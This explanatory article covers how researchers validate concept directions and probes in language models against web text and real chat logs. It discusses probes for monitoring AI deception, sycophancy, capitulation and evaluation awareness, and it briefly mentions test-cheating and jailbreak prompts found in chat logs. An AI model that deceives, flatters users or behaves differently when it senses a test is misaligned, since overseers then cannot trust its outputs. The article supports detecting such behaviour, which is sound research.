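# Checking concept directions in language models against natural text and real conversations

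## What a concept direction is and what natural text can test

A concept direction is a line through the space of a language model's internal numbers that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as fear, deception or the high stakes of a medical question. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode many properties of a text as directions. The further the model's internal state lies along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding property is present. Where this holds, the direction can be used to measure the property. Researchers use such measurements to study models' internals. Developers want to use them for monitoring because, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, they can flag a property with a fraction of the compute needed to have a second model read the same text.

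The weak point of a concept direction is its name, which may not fit what the direction picks up. People choose texts that they think show a concept, compute a direction from them, and name it after that concept. One way to check the name is to score a large amount of text that nobody wrote for this purpose and see what scores high and what does not.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

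A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these vectors contains 4,096 numbers.

Most of the work on concept directions takes its activations from the residual stream, a picture of the model that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, which starts out as a representation of the token alone. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the step, somewhat simplified, as

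next vector = current vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at a bland word like "okay" can carry information about the whole conversation up to that point. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. The activation vector changes from layer to layer, so a direction is specific to one layer of one model.

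### Two ways to get a direction

Both common methods start from two sets of texts, positives where the concept is present and negatives where it is absent. The researcher runs the model on every text and keeps one activation for each, often the average over the text's tokens.

Difference-in-means takes the mean activation of the positives, μ⁺, and subtracts the mean activation of the negatives, μ⁻:

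v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the difference between mean activations on true and false statements, a method they called mass-mean probing. It requires no training. When the texts come in pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the texts in each pair have in common, so the result depends heavily on which texts the positive examples are compared with. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotion words from model-written stories and subtracted the average across emotions. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, object that a vector for "calm" made this way mostly follows a general axis from pleasant to unpleasant, because most of the other emotions are negative. They instead subtract a named opposite ("anxious"), which gives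 a different vector that would also be labelled "calm".

The other method trains a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression. For an activation h the classifier computes a probability that the concept is present,

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 on the positives and close to 0 on the negatives. The direction is w, which stands at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. Difference-in-means uses only the centers of the two classes. The classifier, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, fits all the training activations and can separate the classes better when their centers are a poor guide.

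Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions even when a model's activations have only three numbers. Suppose two fearful texts give (4, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 3), and two neutral texts give (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The means are (3, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 1), so the difference-in-means direction is v = (2, 1, 2). Marks and Tegmark point out that when a flat boundary can separate the data, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Here the nearest points on the two sides are (2, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 1), and the widest-margin direction is the difference between them, w = (1, 0, 2), which gives the second number no weight. Both directions separate the four texts perfectly, and they lie about 27 degrees apart.

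In real models, the directions found by different methods can differ far more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, compared difference-in-means, a variant corrected for the spread of the data, and logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B. The average cosine between pairs of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. All three methods separated the classes cleanly, so clean separation cannot show which direction, if any, represents the concept.

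### Reading with a direction and steering with it

To read with a direction is to measure how far an activation points along it. There are two usual scores. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; the cosine then divides by both lengths:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The direction v = (2, 1, 2) from above has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Two new activations, A = (1, 2, 2) and B = (2, 6, 3), have lengths 3 and 7.

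| | Dot product with v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| B = (2, 6, 3) | 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 | 16 / (7 × 3) = 0.76 |

B has the higher dot product because it is a long vector, while A has the higher cosine because a larger share of it lies along v. The choice of score can therefore change which passages a corpus search ranks highest. Scherbakov and colleagues use the cosine. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, uses the dot product with the direction scaled to length 1. A probe is a direction or small classifier used for reading.

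Steering changes the model's computation by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and running the remaining layers on the result. With α = 1, A becomes (3, 3, 4) and its dot product with v rises from 8 to 17. This rise follows from arithmetic and would occur for any direction, even a meaningless one. Whether the model then writes more fearfully depends on how its later layers process the change. In AXBENCH, two kinds of direction that detected concepts equally well differed greatly in how well they steered the model.

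### Why a direction can separate its texts and still have the wrong name

Checking that a direction separates the kind of texts it came from is a weak test. Those texts are usually synthetic, since real examples of, say, an assistant deceiving its user are hard to collect. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write about two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, at a total cost of roughly $500. Stories that one model writes to one kind of prompt tend to share topic, style and length as well as the concept, and the difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. A confound is a property that accompanies the concept in this way and can produce the score in its place. Scherbakov and colleagues try to prevent confounds by generating both stories of a pair from one shared setup. Sofroniew and colleagues did not pair their stories this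 way, and found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes changed their scores. They removed the main patterns of variation in neutral text from their vectors but still thought some confounds were likely to remain.

Holding back part of the data for testing does not help much, because the held-back texts have the same confounds as the rest. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, three of five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-back texts. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.) A perfect score shows that the positive and negative texts differ, but it does not identify the difference.

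Classifiers that use only word counts often detect concepts nearly as well as directions do. In AXBENCH, one such classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.914, against 0.942 for difference-in-means and 0.940 for trained probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) ran a similar control on directions for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. A high AUROC on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures anything deeper than surface features. Directions should be judged by how much they improve on those features, a point *How Language Models Choose Sides* makes about its own probes. These results don't prove that the directions follow vocabulary, since some concepts really do show in the choice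 of words.

Sometimes the texts used to build a direction encode a different contrast from the one its label names. For *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), human reviewers examined the contrast pairs behind a set of directions. None of the ten "moral valence" pairs they rated got a clean consensus, because the negative passages were morally bad when the label called for morally neutral ones. The pairs still separated well and gave a stable direction, but it ran from good to bad, so a passage about a cruel act would land at the low end despite its moral content.

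Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more worrying case in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They trained probes for correct answers on two sets of answer pairs. In one set the model already gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong one, and in the other it favored the wrong answer. Both sets were labeled correctly. On the same test questions, probes from the first set did better than ranking answers by their probability, and probes from the second did worse. Probes trained only on wrong answers, some more probable than others, still picked out correct ones. On this account, the "correctness" direction follows how probable the model finds an answer. It looks like correctness wherever the two agree, so test questions on which the model is mostly right would not reveal the problem. The result may not carry over to every truth direction. Marks and Tegmark anticipated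 this problem and included negated statements, for which truth and probability are negatively correlated.

### Four claims in one

The sentence "this direction means deception" packs together four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Sensitivity: the score is high when the concept is present.
2. Specificity: the score stays low when the concept is absent.
3. Transfer: sensitivity and specificity hold up in kinds of text that played no part in building the direction.
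4. Effect: the direction affects what the model does, in the way the concept would lead one to expect.

A fear direction lacks sensitivity if it responds to horror stories but not to a terse, frightened email. It can also lack specificity, responding to any strong emotion rather than just fear. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that their own vectors may have this second problem, since a large score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

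Results vary most on how well a direction transfers to new text. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a direction fitted on isolated words in Llama2-7B had an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 on other words in Wikipedia sentences. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes fell from 1.000 to 0.722 at best on two new sets of examples combined. Their probes for high-stakes situations, trained on synthetic prompts, lost between 0.20 and 0.28 on real conversations. The drop was small when the new texts kept the format of the old ones, but large otherwise. Part of the solution is a better building set. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) found that 110 to 170 synthetic samples were enough for a high-stakes probe on one Gemma model, while a probe for instructions needed 350 or more. It advises developers to write down the kinds of conversation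 a concept covers before generating any samples.

Natural text can test sensitivity, specificity and transfer, but not effect, because scoring text only reads the model's activations and doesn't change them. A model may compute information that later layers never use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model. A direction for capitulation (giving up an answer under pressure) predicted the behavior significantly better than chance, but removing it from the model's activations did not change the behavior.

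How much a direction's effect on the model matters depends on the use. An operator who wants an alarm for risky conversations can use a direction that has no effect on the model, as long as it detects those conversations reliably, but someone who wants to explain the model needs a direction that does affect it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a philosophical paper on when a unit in a model stands for exactly one thing, makes causal relevance part of the definition and so treats several other familiar criteria as inconclusive evidence.

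### Web text and logged conversations

A natural corpus is text that nobody wrote to test the direction. It can include text written by a model, which makes up half of any chat log. Two kinds are common. Web text, such as the OpenWebText collection, covers many subjects and styles and is mostly written by people for other people. Logged conversations, such as the million user chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M, include an assistant's replies and so resemble the text a monitor will process in deployment. Scherbakov and colleagues scored 128,000 items from each, and Sofroniew and colleagues used a mixture of both kinds.

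Web text and conversations reveal different errors in a concept direction. Web text can show that a deception direction also activates on crime fiction or political commentary, but only conversations can show that it activates whenever an assistant apologizes. Neither corpus is labeled for the concept, so someone has to judge whether each passage contains it.

### Counting hits and misses

Once passages are labeled and scores above a threshold count as flags, each passage falls into one of four cells, according to its label and whether it is flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages contain the concept. Wu and colleagues used about the same share, one percent, in their imbalanced test, reasoning that most concepts are rare in real text.

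| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall measures sensitivity. It is the share of passages with the concept that the direction flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate measures specificity. It is the share of passages without the concept that the direction flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 278, or 29%, so more than two-thirds of the flags are false despite the low false-positive rate. On a balanced test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, the same direction at the same threshold would flag 80 positives and 2 negatives, for a precision of 98%.

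AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. In the three-dimensional example, the fearful texts score 16 and 12 on the dot product and the neutral ones score 4 and 6, so the positive scores higher in all four pairs and the AUROC is 1. If we add a fearful text that scores 5, the positive scores higher in five of six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, it stays the same whether the concept appears in half of all passages or in one in a hundred. Precision, however, depends on how common the concept is. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to their test, the F1 score of difference-in-means, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.71 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

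## Choosing the text, the layer and the score

Before reading any passages, a researcher has to choose which texts to score, in what format, at which layer, and how to combine a few hundred token activations into one number. Recall, precision and AUROC all depend on these choices, and any of them can change which passages score highest. A researcher who tries twenty combinations and keeps the one with the most convincing passages has partly selected for luck, so it is better to make these choices on separate data and then keep them fixed.

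### Building the direction twice

There is little point in scoring a corpus with a direction that changes when it is rebuilt from a second batch of texts. Scherbakov and colleagues checked for this in their 1,036 pairs of opposites by computing each vector from two separate batches of stories and taking the cosine between the two results. They also measured how well the vectors separated stories not used to build them. The table gives medians over all pairs, with the range across three models. A pole is one side of a pair, such as honesty or deception.

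| Stories per pole | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two separately built vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (half of the full 1,000) | not given | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per pole, a vector already classifies well, yet two such vectors lie about 65 degrees apart. A simple model accounts for this. A vector from N stories per pole is the true difference of means plus noise from the particular stories. In a space of thousands of dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so it blurs the scores of new stories without reversing them. Two vectors share the true difference but not the noise, which gives

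cos ≈ S / (S + E/N)

where S is the squared length of the true difference and E/N the squared length of the noise. A cosine of 0.43 at N = 8 puts the noise at 1.3 times the signal. With sixteen times as many stories the ratio falls to 0.08 and the predicted cosine rises to 0.92, in line with the measured values. By the same formula a cosine of 0.95 takes about 200 stories, so a small pilot is enough to plan with. The halves of 500 did better than the 0.98 that the formula predicts, probably because there each story stayed with its matched opposite and their shared setup cancelled out.

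Some concept vectors need far more text to converge than others. Convergence was slow when the stories for the two poles used similar words. In every model, the slowest 5% included truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal, the kind of concepts that would be useful for safety monitoring.

A reproducible direction can still be mislabeled, because a confound reproduces too. Each half of the full set contained stories from both of the language models that wrote them. Scherbakov and colleagues also compared vectors built from one writer's stories with vectors built from the other's. The cosine was only about 0.87, although each vector still separated the other writer's stories almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993 to 0.998). Part of each direction evidently came from the writer. Comparing directions built from two different sources is therefore a harder and more useful test than splitting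 one source in half.

### Five corpora

Three of the commonly used corpora contain text collected to train language models, and two are logs of conversations with chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describe the logs.

| Corpus | Content | Date | Language | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages that Reddit users linked to | Released 2019 | English | Minimum number of Reddit votes; duplicates removed |
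| The Pile | Academic papers, books, code, web pages and other sources | Released 2020 | Mostly English | Differs by source |
| Common Corpus | Public-domain and openly licensed books, newspapers, official documents and code | Released 2024; many texts far older | Many | By copyright status |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chats with 25 models on a site for comparing them | April–August 2023 | 78% of turns English | Conversations with personal data removed; unsafe ones kept |
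| WildChat | Chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free public page | April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024 | 53% of turns English | Names, phone numbers and similar details removed |

The age of a corpus matters for some directions. Common Corpus contains a lot of old newspaper and book text, which will score high on a direction such as formality because of when it was written. The two chat logs date from before most people used models as agents that run tools over many turns, so they contain few natural examples of a direction like "cheats on a programming test".

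The logs differ in topic as well as in size and date. Zheng and colleagues found that coding and software made up the largest group of topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues classed 62% of a sample of English opening prompts in WildChat as writing help or creative writing and 7% as coding. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both logs, revealed a cluster of WildChat prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Fiction matters a great deal when checking a direction for cruelty or deception, because the stories that users asked for contain plenty of both.

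*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts early. The dataset therefore represents ordinary use poorly, and it is especially unsuitable for checking a direction that is supposed to detect whether someone is testing the model.

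Both logs need cleaning. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that probably came from scripts. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent the same jailbreak prompt, a text meant to bypass a model's restrictions, a total of 3,903 times. If such a prompt scores high, its copies can fill the list of top passages. The larger WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but its later part has huge spikes of traffic, much of which is not conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore uses only the data from before September 2024.

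Cleaning can go too far, however. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the English conversations without a toxicity flag from a WildChat release and reduced them to 2.3 million unique prompts. They then dropped prompts that were over 7,000 characters or opened with known jailbreak text, which left 1.7 million. Those steps suited their aim of collecting ordinary security questions, but in a test of a cruelty direction they would remove most of the real positives. Toxicity filters are also unreliable. Two classifiers together flagged 10.5% of WildChat's user turns, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. When Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. For corpus tests, it seems safest to remove duplicates and junk but not to filter by subject matter.

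### Whose replies are in the log

About half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, and three-quarters of those in WildChat are with GPT-3.5. A researcher who uses these logs to audit a newer model is therefore giving it another model's words. A high deception score on one of the replies shows, at best, that the audited model represents deception when it processes text that describes or contains it. The logs are a fair test of whether the direction's name fits, but they don't show how often the audited model deceives anyone.

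To study behavior, the researcher has to keep the users' prompts, have the audited model write new replies, and score those. Zheng and colleagues suggested regenerating the replies when they released their data. Kim and colleagues did this with WildChat because its original replies came from outdated models. They generated ten replies to each prompt and found that a commercial model's replies sometimes contradicted each other, so one reply per prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

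Replacing replies is easy for the first exchange but awkward after that, because the user's next message responds to a reply that no longer exists. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, which used WildChat and a second log. In their main experiments, they kept the logged replies as history and generated only the current one. Leaving out the earlier replies then lowered quality modestly. When the history contained each model's own replies instead, leaving them out often made little difference, so the source of the history can change an experiment's result. They also found that errors and quirks of style in earlier replies carry over into later ones. A usable compromise is to run the behavioral test only on opening prompts and on later messages that make sense alone, which were 36% of the later messages in their data.

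Scoring both the logged and the regenerated replies to the same prompts takes little extra work. If the two sets of scores differ a lot, results from the logs are weak evidence of how the audited model behaves.

### Chat format or raw text

A chat model takes its input in a template with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Web text has no turns, and if a researcher puts a web page in the user's turn, the model will process it as a request. Researchers usually run web text unchanged through the base model (the version from before chat training) and run conversations through the chat model with the template. Scherbakov and colleagues did this and built vectors separately for each format. But web text and conversations then differ in model, format and vector, so a gap between the two results could have several causes.

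The directions themselves change only moderately with the format. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted them from the same stories in five formats, and directions from the two least similar formats still had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.92, depending on the model. Directions for comforting or physical violence hardly changed, while those for verbosity, for stating assumptions and for whether a text mentions the model's training changed most. The directions that changed most concern how a reply is presented, and the texts used to build them should have the same format as the texts to be scored.

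### Which layer

In the first layers, a direction works much like a word list. Scherbakov and colleagues measured what a token's score correlates with at each layer of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using 3.3 million tokens from their stories. The score's correlation with whether the current word was typical of one pole fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.08 at the last. Its correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22. A layer that is too early can therefore be recognized by its top tokens, which will be the same few words regardless of context.

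Middle layers are the common choice, though the best depth varies. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly took readings about two-thirds of the way through the model, where they had evidence that it represents the emotion that shapes its upcoming words. Scherbakov and colleagues separated held-out stories best at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, 14 of 32 in Llama and 22 of 42 in Gemma. Long texts don't help in choosing a layer. A probe on Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.95 at every layer when given 128 tokens of a story, but only at layers 18 to 27 when given 64.

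Reporting whichever layer does best on the test itself can inflate the result. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction for whether a model is talking to a real user or to an evaluator, and compared each prompt's score with how strongly the model's text showed awareness of a test. The highest correlation over all layers of six models was 0.188. Random directions, given the same choice of layers and several tries, reached 0.134 in that model and did better than the real direction in four of the other five. Running random directions through the whole procedure takes little compute and shows how much of a result comes from being able to choose the layer.

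Taking each text's highest score over a range of layers, as Scherbakov and colleagues did in their corpus search, has a similar weakness. Every text has a dozen chances to score high, and if cosines are higher at one layer for all texts, most of the maxima will come from that layer.

### Last token, mean or maximum

Scoring a passage requires a rule for combining the activations of its tokens. The last token is a natural choice for measuring what the model is about to do. Sofroniew and colleagues read their emotion vectors at the colon after the word "Assistant", immediately before the reply, and the scores there predicted the scores on the reply. The last token of a web passage cut off mid-sentence has no such role.

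Scoring only the last token can also miss a signal altogether. Heidari and colleagues tested whether their direction separated WildChat prompts from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In five of the six models, the last-token score worked best somewhere between the early-middle and late layers. In Nemotron3-49B, it gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to 0.5 (chance) in all the rest. Averaging the score over all tokens separated the two sets again from the middle layers on.

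This result is weaker than it sounds, because the AUROC of the averaged score was about 0.3. The benchmark questions tended to score as more like ordinary use than the real conversations did, which is the opposite of what the direction's name implies. Flipping the sign would not have solved the problem, because the sign that fit two other benchmarks was the opposite one, and a cutoff set on them did worse than chance on MASK. The average clearly reflected some difference between the two sets of prompts, but Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the sets also differ in topic, style and length, and an average over every token seems likely to reflect those differences. If changing the readout makes a direction work, the new readout needs its own test on new data, including a test of the sign.

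Means have the further drawback that they dilute short signals. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, of which 12 have a cosine of 0.5 with a fear direction and the rest 0, while a second passage has a cosine of 0.05 at every token. The mean ranks the second passage higher (0.05 against 0.03), although only the first contains anything a reader would call frightened. The maximum gets this case right, but it lets one freak token decide, and longer texts have more tokens to try. Scherbakov and colleagues used a compromise, a weighted sum of the upper quantiles of the token scores:

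s = q₀.₇₅ + 1.5 q₀.₉₀ + 2 q₀.₉₅ + 2.5 q₀.₉₉

Here q₀.₉₅ is the value that 95% of the tokens do not exceed. The first passage gets 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 and the second gets 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. A single outlier among 200 tokens would have no effect. The only justification for the weights is that they worked. Very long conversations raise separate problems for live monitors.

### Dot product, cosine and oversized tokens

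The choice between dot product and cosine matters because a few tokens have activation vectors that are far longer than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found these enormous activations at the first token of a text, whatever that token was. In some models they also appeared at the first period or line break, and in others at further punctuation and words like "and" or "of". The extreme values occur in a few fixed dimensions. New model designs are unlikely to eliminate them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same outlier at the first token formed there.

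Suppose ordinary activations have length 10 and the direction has length 1. The first token's activation has an entry of 1,000 in one dimension, and the direction's entry there is only 0.02. That dimension alone gives the first token a dot product of 20, twice what an ordinary token could score by pointing exactly along the direction. In a mean over tokens, this adds 0.1 to the score of a 200-token text and 1.0 to that of a 20-token text, so short texts rank highest whatever they are about. If the top passages are all very short, or their highest-scoring token is always the first, the scores may mistakenly include the first token. Using the cosine reduces the first token's score to about 0.02, but that score is still meaningless.

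Such tokens are best left out under either score. Scherbakov and colleagues excluded template markers, special tokens and padding from their corpus scores. When building vectors, both they and Sofroniew and colleagues skipped roughly the first 50 tokens of each story, which also gives the concept time to appear. Neither rule is certain to exclude an oversized period or "of" later in the text, so plotting the activation lengths and dropping any token whose activation is many times longer than the median is also worthwhile. Dropping all punctuation would be a mistake. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, punctuation tokens carried a clearer signal of the concept than content words did, presumably because the model gathers information about the preceding text there.

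### Removing what neutral text has in common

To take the patterns of neutral text out of their emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main axes along which the activations vary (their principal components), and kept enough of them to explain half the variance. They then subtracted from each emotion vector its share along every such axis u, where u has length 1:

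v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − …

If v = (2, 1, 2) and the single neutral axis is u = (0, 0, 1), the result is v′ = (2, 1, 0). The dot-product score then falls from 8 to 4 for passage A = (1, 2, 2) and from 16 to 10 for passage B = (2, 6, 3).

In the emotion study, this step smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, and the main findings held without it. It could do more harm to other concepts, such as formality, which varies a lot in emotionally neutral text, so the step might remove most of a formality direction. The neutral set therefore has to be neutral with respect to the concept being tested. The cosine between v and v′ shows how much the step removed (in the example it is 0.75, a large change). If the top passages for v and v′ differ much, somebody should read both lists.

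### Standardizing the scores

Activations at a given layer have a large part in common, whatever the text. A direction that happens to lie near this common part gets a high cosine from everything. As long as the researcher ranks passages along one direction at one layer, the offset makes no difference, since it raises all of them equally. It does matter for the question of which of several directions stands out in a passage. For that, Scherbakov and colleagues converted each cosine c into a z-score,

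z = (c − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that direction's scores over a reference set. Suppose a passage has a cosine of 0.30 with a fear direction and 0.22 with a formality direction:

| Direction | Cosine | Web text: μ, σ | z against web text | Assistant replies: μ, σ | z against assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.15, 0.05 | 3.0 |
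| Formality | 0.22 | 0.10, 0.04 | 3.0 | 0.20, 0.04 | 0.5 |

Fear ranks above formality by raw cosine. Formality ranks higher when the scores are measured against web text, because the fear score is only slightly above its usual value on web pages, while the formality score is far above its own. Fear ranks higher again when the scores are measured against assistant replies, which are nearly always formal and seldom fearful. All three rankings are arithmetically correct, but a z-score means very little unless its reference set is stated.

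The reference set also affects which differences are visible. In a test with coding agents, Scherbakov and colleagues standardized each score against all the tokens the agent wrote in the same episode. This shows changes within an episode, such as a fear score that rises as failures accumulate. But every episode then averages zero, so one with a high fear score throughout looks the same as one with a low score throughout. Comparing episodes with each other, or this month's conversations with last month's, requires calculating μ and σ from one fixed set of texts.

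## Reading the highest-scoring passages

Once every passage in a corpus has a score, the quickest way to test a direction's name is to read the highest-scoring passages. If the top passages for a direction called "fear" are recipes, the name is wrong. Passages about frightened people support the name, but less strongly than they seem to, because the top passages of most directions, even random ones, have something in common.

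### From scores to a reading list

The procedure has five steps.

1. Score every passage, with the layer and readout fixed beforehand.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
3. Take the passages at both ends of the ranking.
4. Mark the tokens that contribute most to the score.
5. Mix the passages with others, and have people or a model judge them without knowing which direction they came from or what its label is.

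Deleting exact copies is not enough for the second step, because a press release that forty websites have each edited slightly will still take forty places in the ranking. A simple remedy is to go down the ranking and skip any passage that shares a long run of words with one already on the list.

Which passages should score lowest depends on how the researcher built the direction. If the researcher subtracted a named opposite, as in calm minus anxious, the lowest passages should be anxious ones. If the researcher subtracted the average of many emotions, the lowest passages need not express an opposite emotion. In one conversation that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, most of the assistant's text scored negative on the "loving" vector, but it was businesslike rather than hateful. Reading passages from both ends can also expose a direction built on the wrong contrast, such as the "moral valence"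 direction that really ran from good to bad.

Marking the tokens where the score peaks helps because a passage contains a lot besides the concept. If a thriller scores high for fear but the peaks all fall on the name of a city, the score may be unrelated to the frightening plot. Readers still need the surrounding text, since a peak on a comma can reflect the whole clause before it.

### A sweep with 171 emotion vectors

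Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built their emotion vectors for the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the model over Common Corpus, parts of The Pile, LMSYS-Chat-1M and another set of conversations between people and assistants. For some emotions, they published the highest-scoring snippets and highlighted tokens above the dataset's 90th percentile. They concluded that the vectors score high on text that illustrates the right emotion. They supported this with the snippets but did not report how many of the top passages did not fit.

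A similar sweep was most useful for revealing that a probe had failed. The emotion vectors seemed to track the emotion relevant to the current words, and Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know whether the model also persistently represents a speaker's emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish 15 emotions. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But on natural documents, even its top-scoring passages had very low scores and little discernible emotion. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

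Top passages that don't fit a direction's name can therefore be stronger evidence against the name than fitting passages are for it, as long as the corpus contains the concept. Web pages and chats contain plenty of emotion. The case also shows why the raw scores should be shown with the passages, because every direction has fifty top passages, even one that barely responds to anything in the corpus.

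Sofroniew and colleagues also ranked transcripts from over 6,000 evaluation scenarios by the average score on the assistant's tokens, and read the top fifty for each vector. "Surprised" peaked when the assistant noticed that a contract the user had mentioned was not attached. "Desperate" rose when the assistant noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Sofroniew and colleagues chose these cases for being interesting or not obvious, so we can't use them to estimate how often the vectors behave this way.

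In transcripts from the model's training, most high scores came from text in which emotion was part of the task, such as playing a character, or from emotional material in the prompt. The published examples were mostly exceptions in which the emotion seemed to be the assistant's own reaction, such as a high "panicked" score when a count came to 21 customers and the document listed 20. Someone who saw only those examples would get the wrong idea of what usually raises the score.

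### A search for 1,036 pairs of opposites

Scherbakov and colleagues counted the hits among their highest-scoring texts. They kept up to 256 tokens of each web text or conversation turn and removed duplicates, repetitive items and texts of fewer than eight tokens. For each pole of each pair, they then took the 128 highest-scoring texts in each corpus, roughly the top 0.1% of the 128,000 they sampled.

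To check a candidate, they marked the five tokens with the largest cosines, positive or negative, and added up to three tokens of context on either side. They adapted this marking from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which used a language model to describe directions and test the descriptions. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, rated each marked span 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly the span expressed the pole matching its sign. A text passed if at least one span for the right pole got a 2.

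The table shows how many of the 1,036 pairs had at least a given number of verified texts in whichever corpus yielded more.

| Verified texts | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1,036 | 1,036 | 1,036 |
| At least 16 | 1,025 | 1,026 | 1,030 |
| At least 64 | 920 | 934 | 953 |

Broad contrasts of style, such as formal versus casual, had the most verified texts, while specialized coding faults and attacks on a model's safeguards had the fewest. A low count may mean only that the concept is rare. If one text in 10,000 concerns a memory error, a sample of 128,000 contains about 13 such texts, so even with a perfect direction, only about a tenth of the 128 highest-scoring texts would concern memory errors.

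Over all pairs, 49.1% to 54.1% of the candidates passed, depending on the model and corpus. The judge found no span that was clearly on target in the remaining half or so. That is a high failure rate for texts ranked in the top 0.1%, though two features of the procedure may have caused good texts to be rejected.

The judge had instructions to give a score of 0 to punctuation and generic wording. Punctuation can carry a clear signal of the concept, so some correct peaks probably failed because the text at the peak seemed to have no content.

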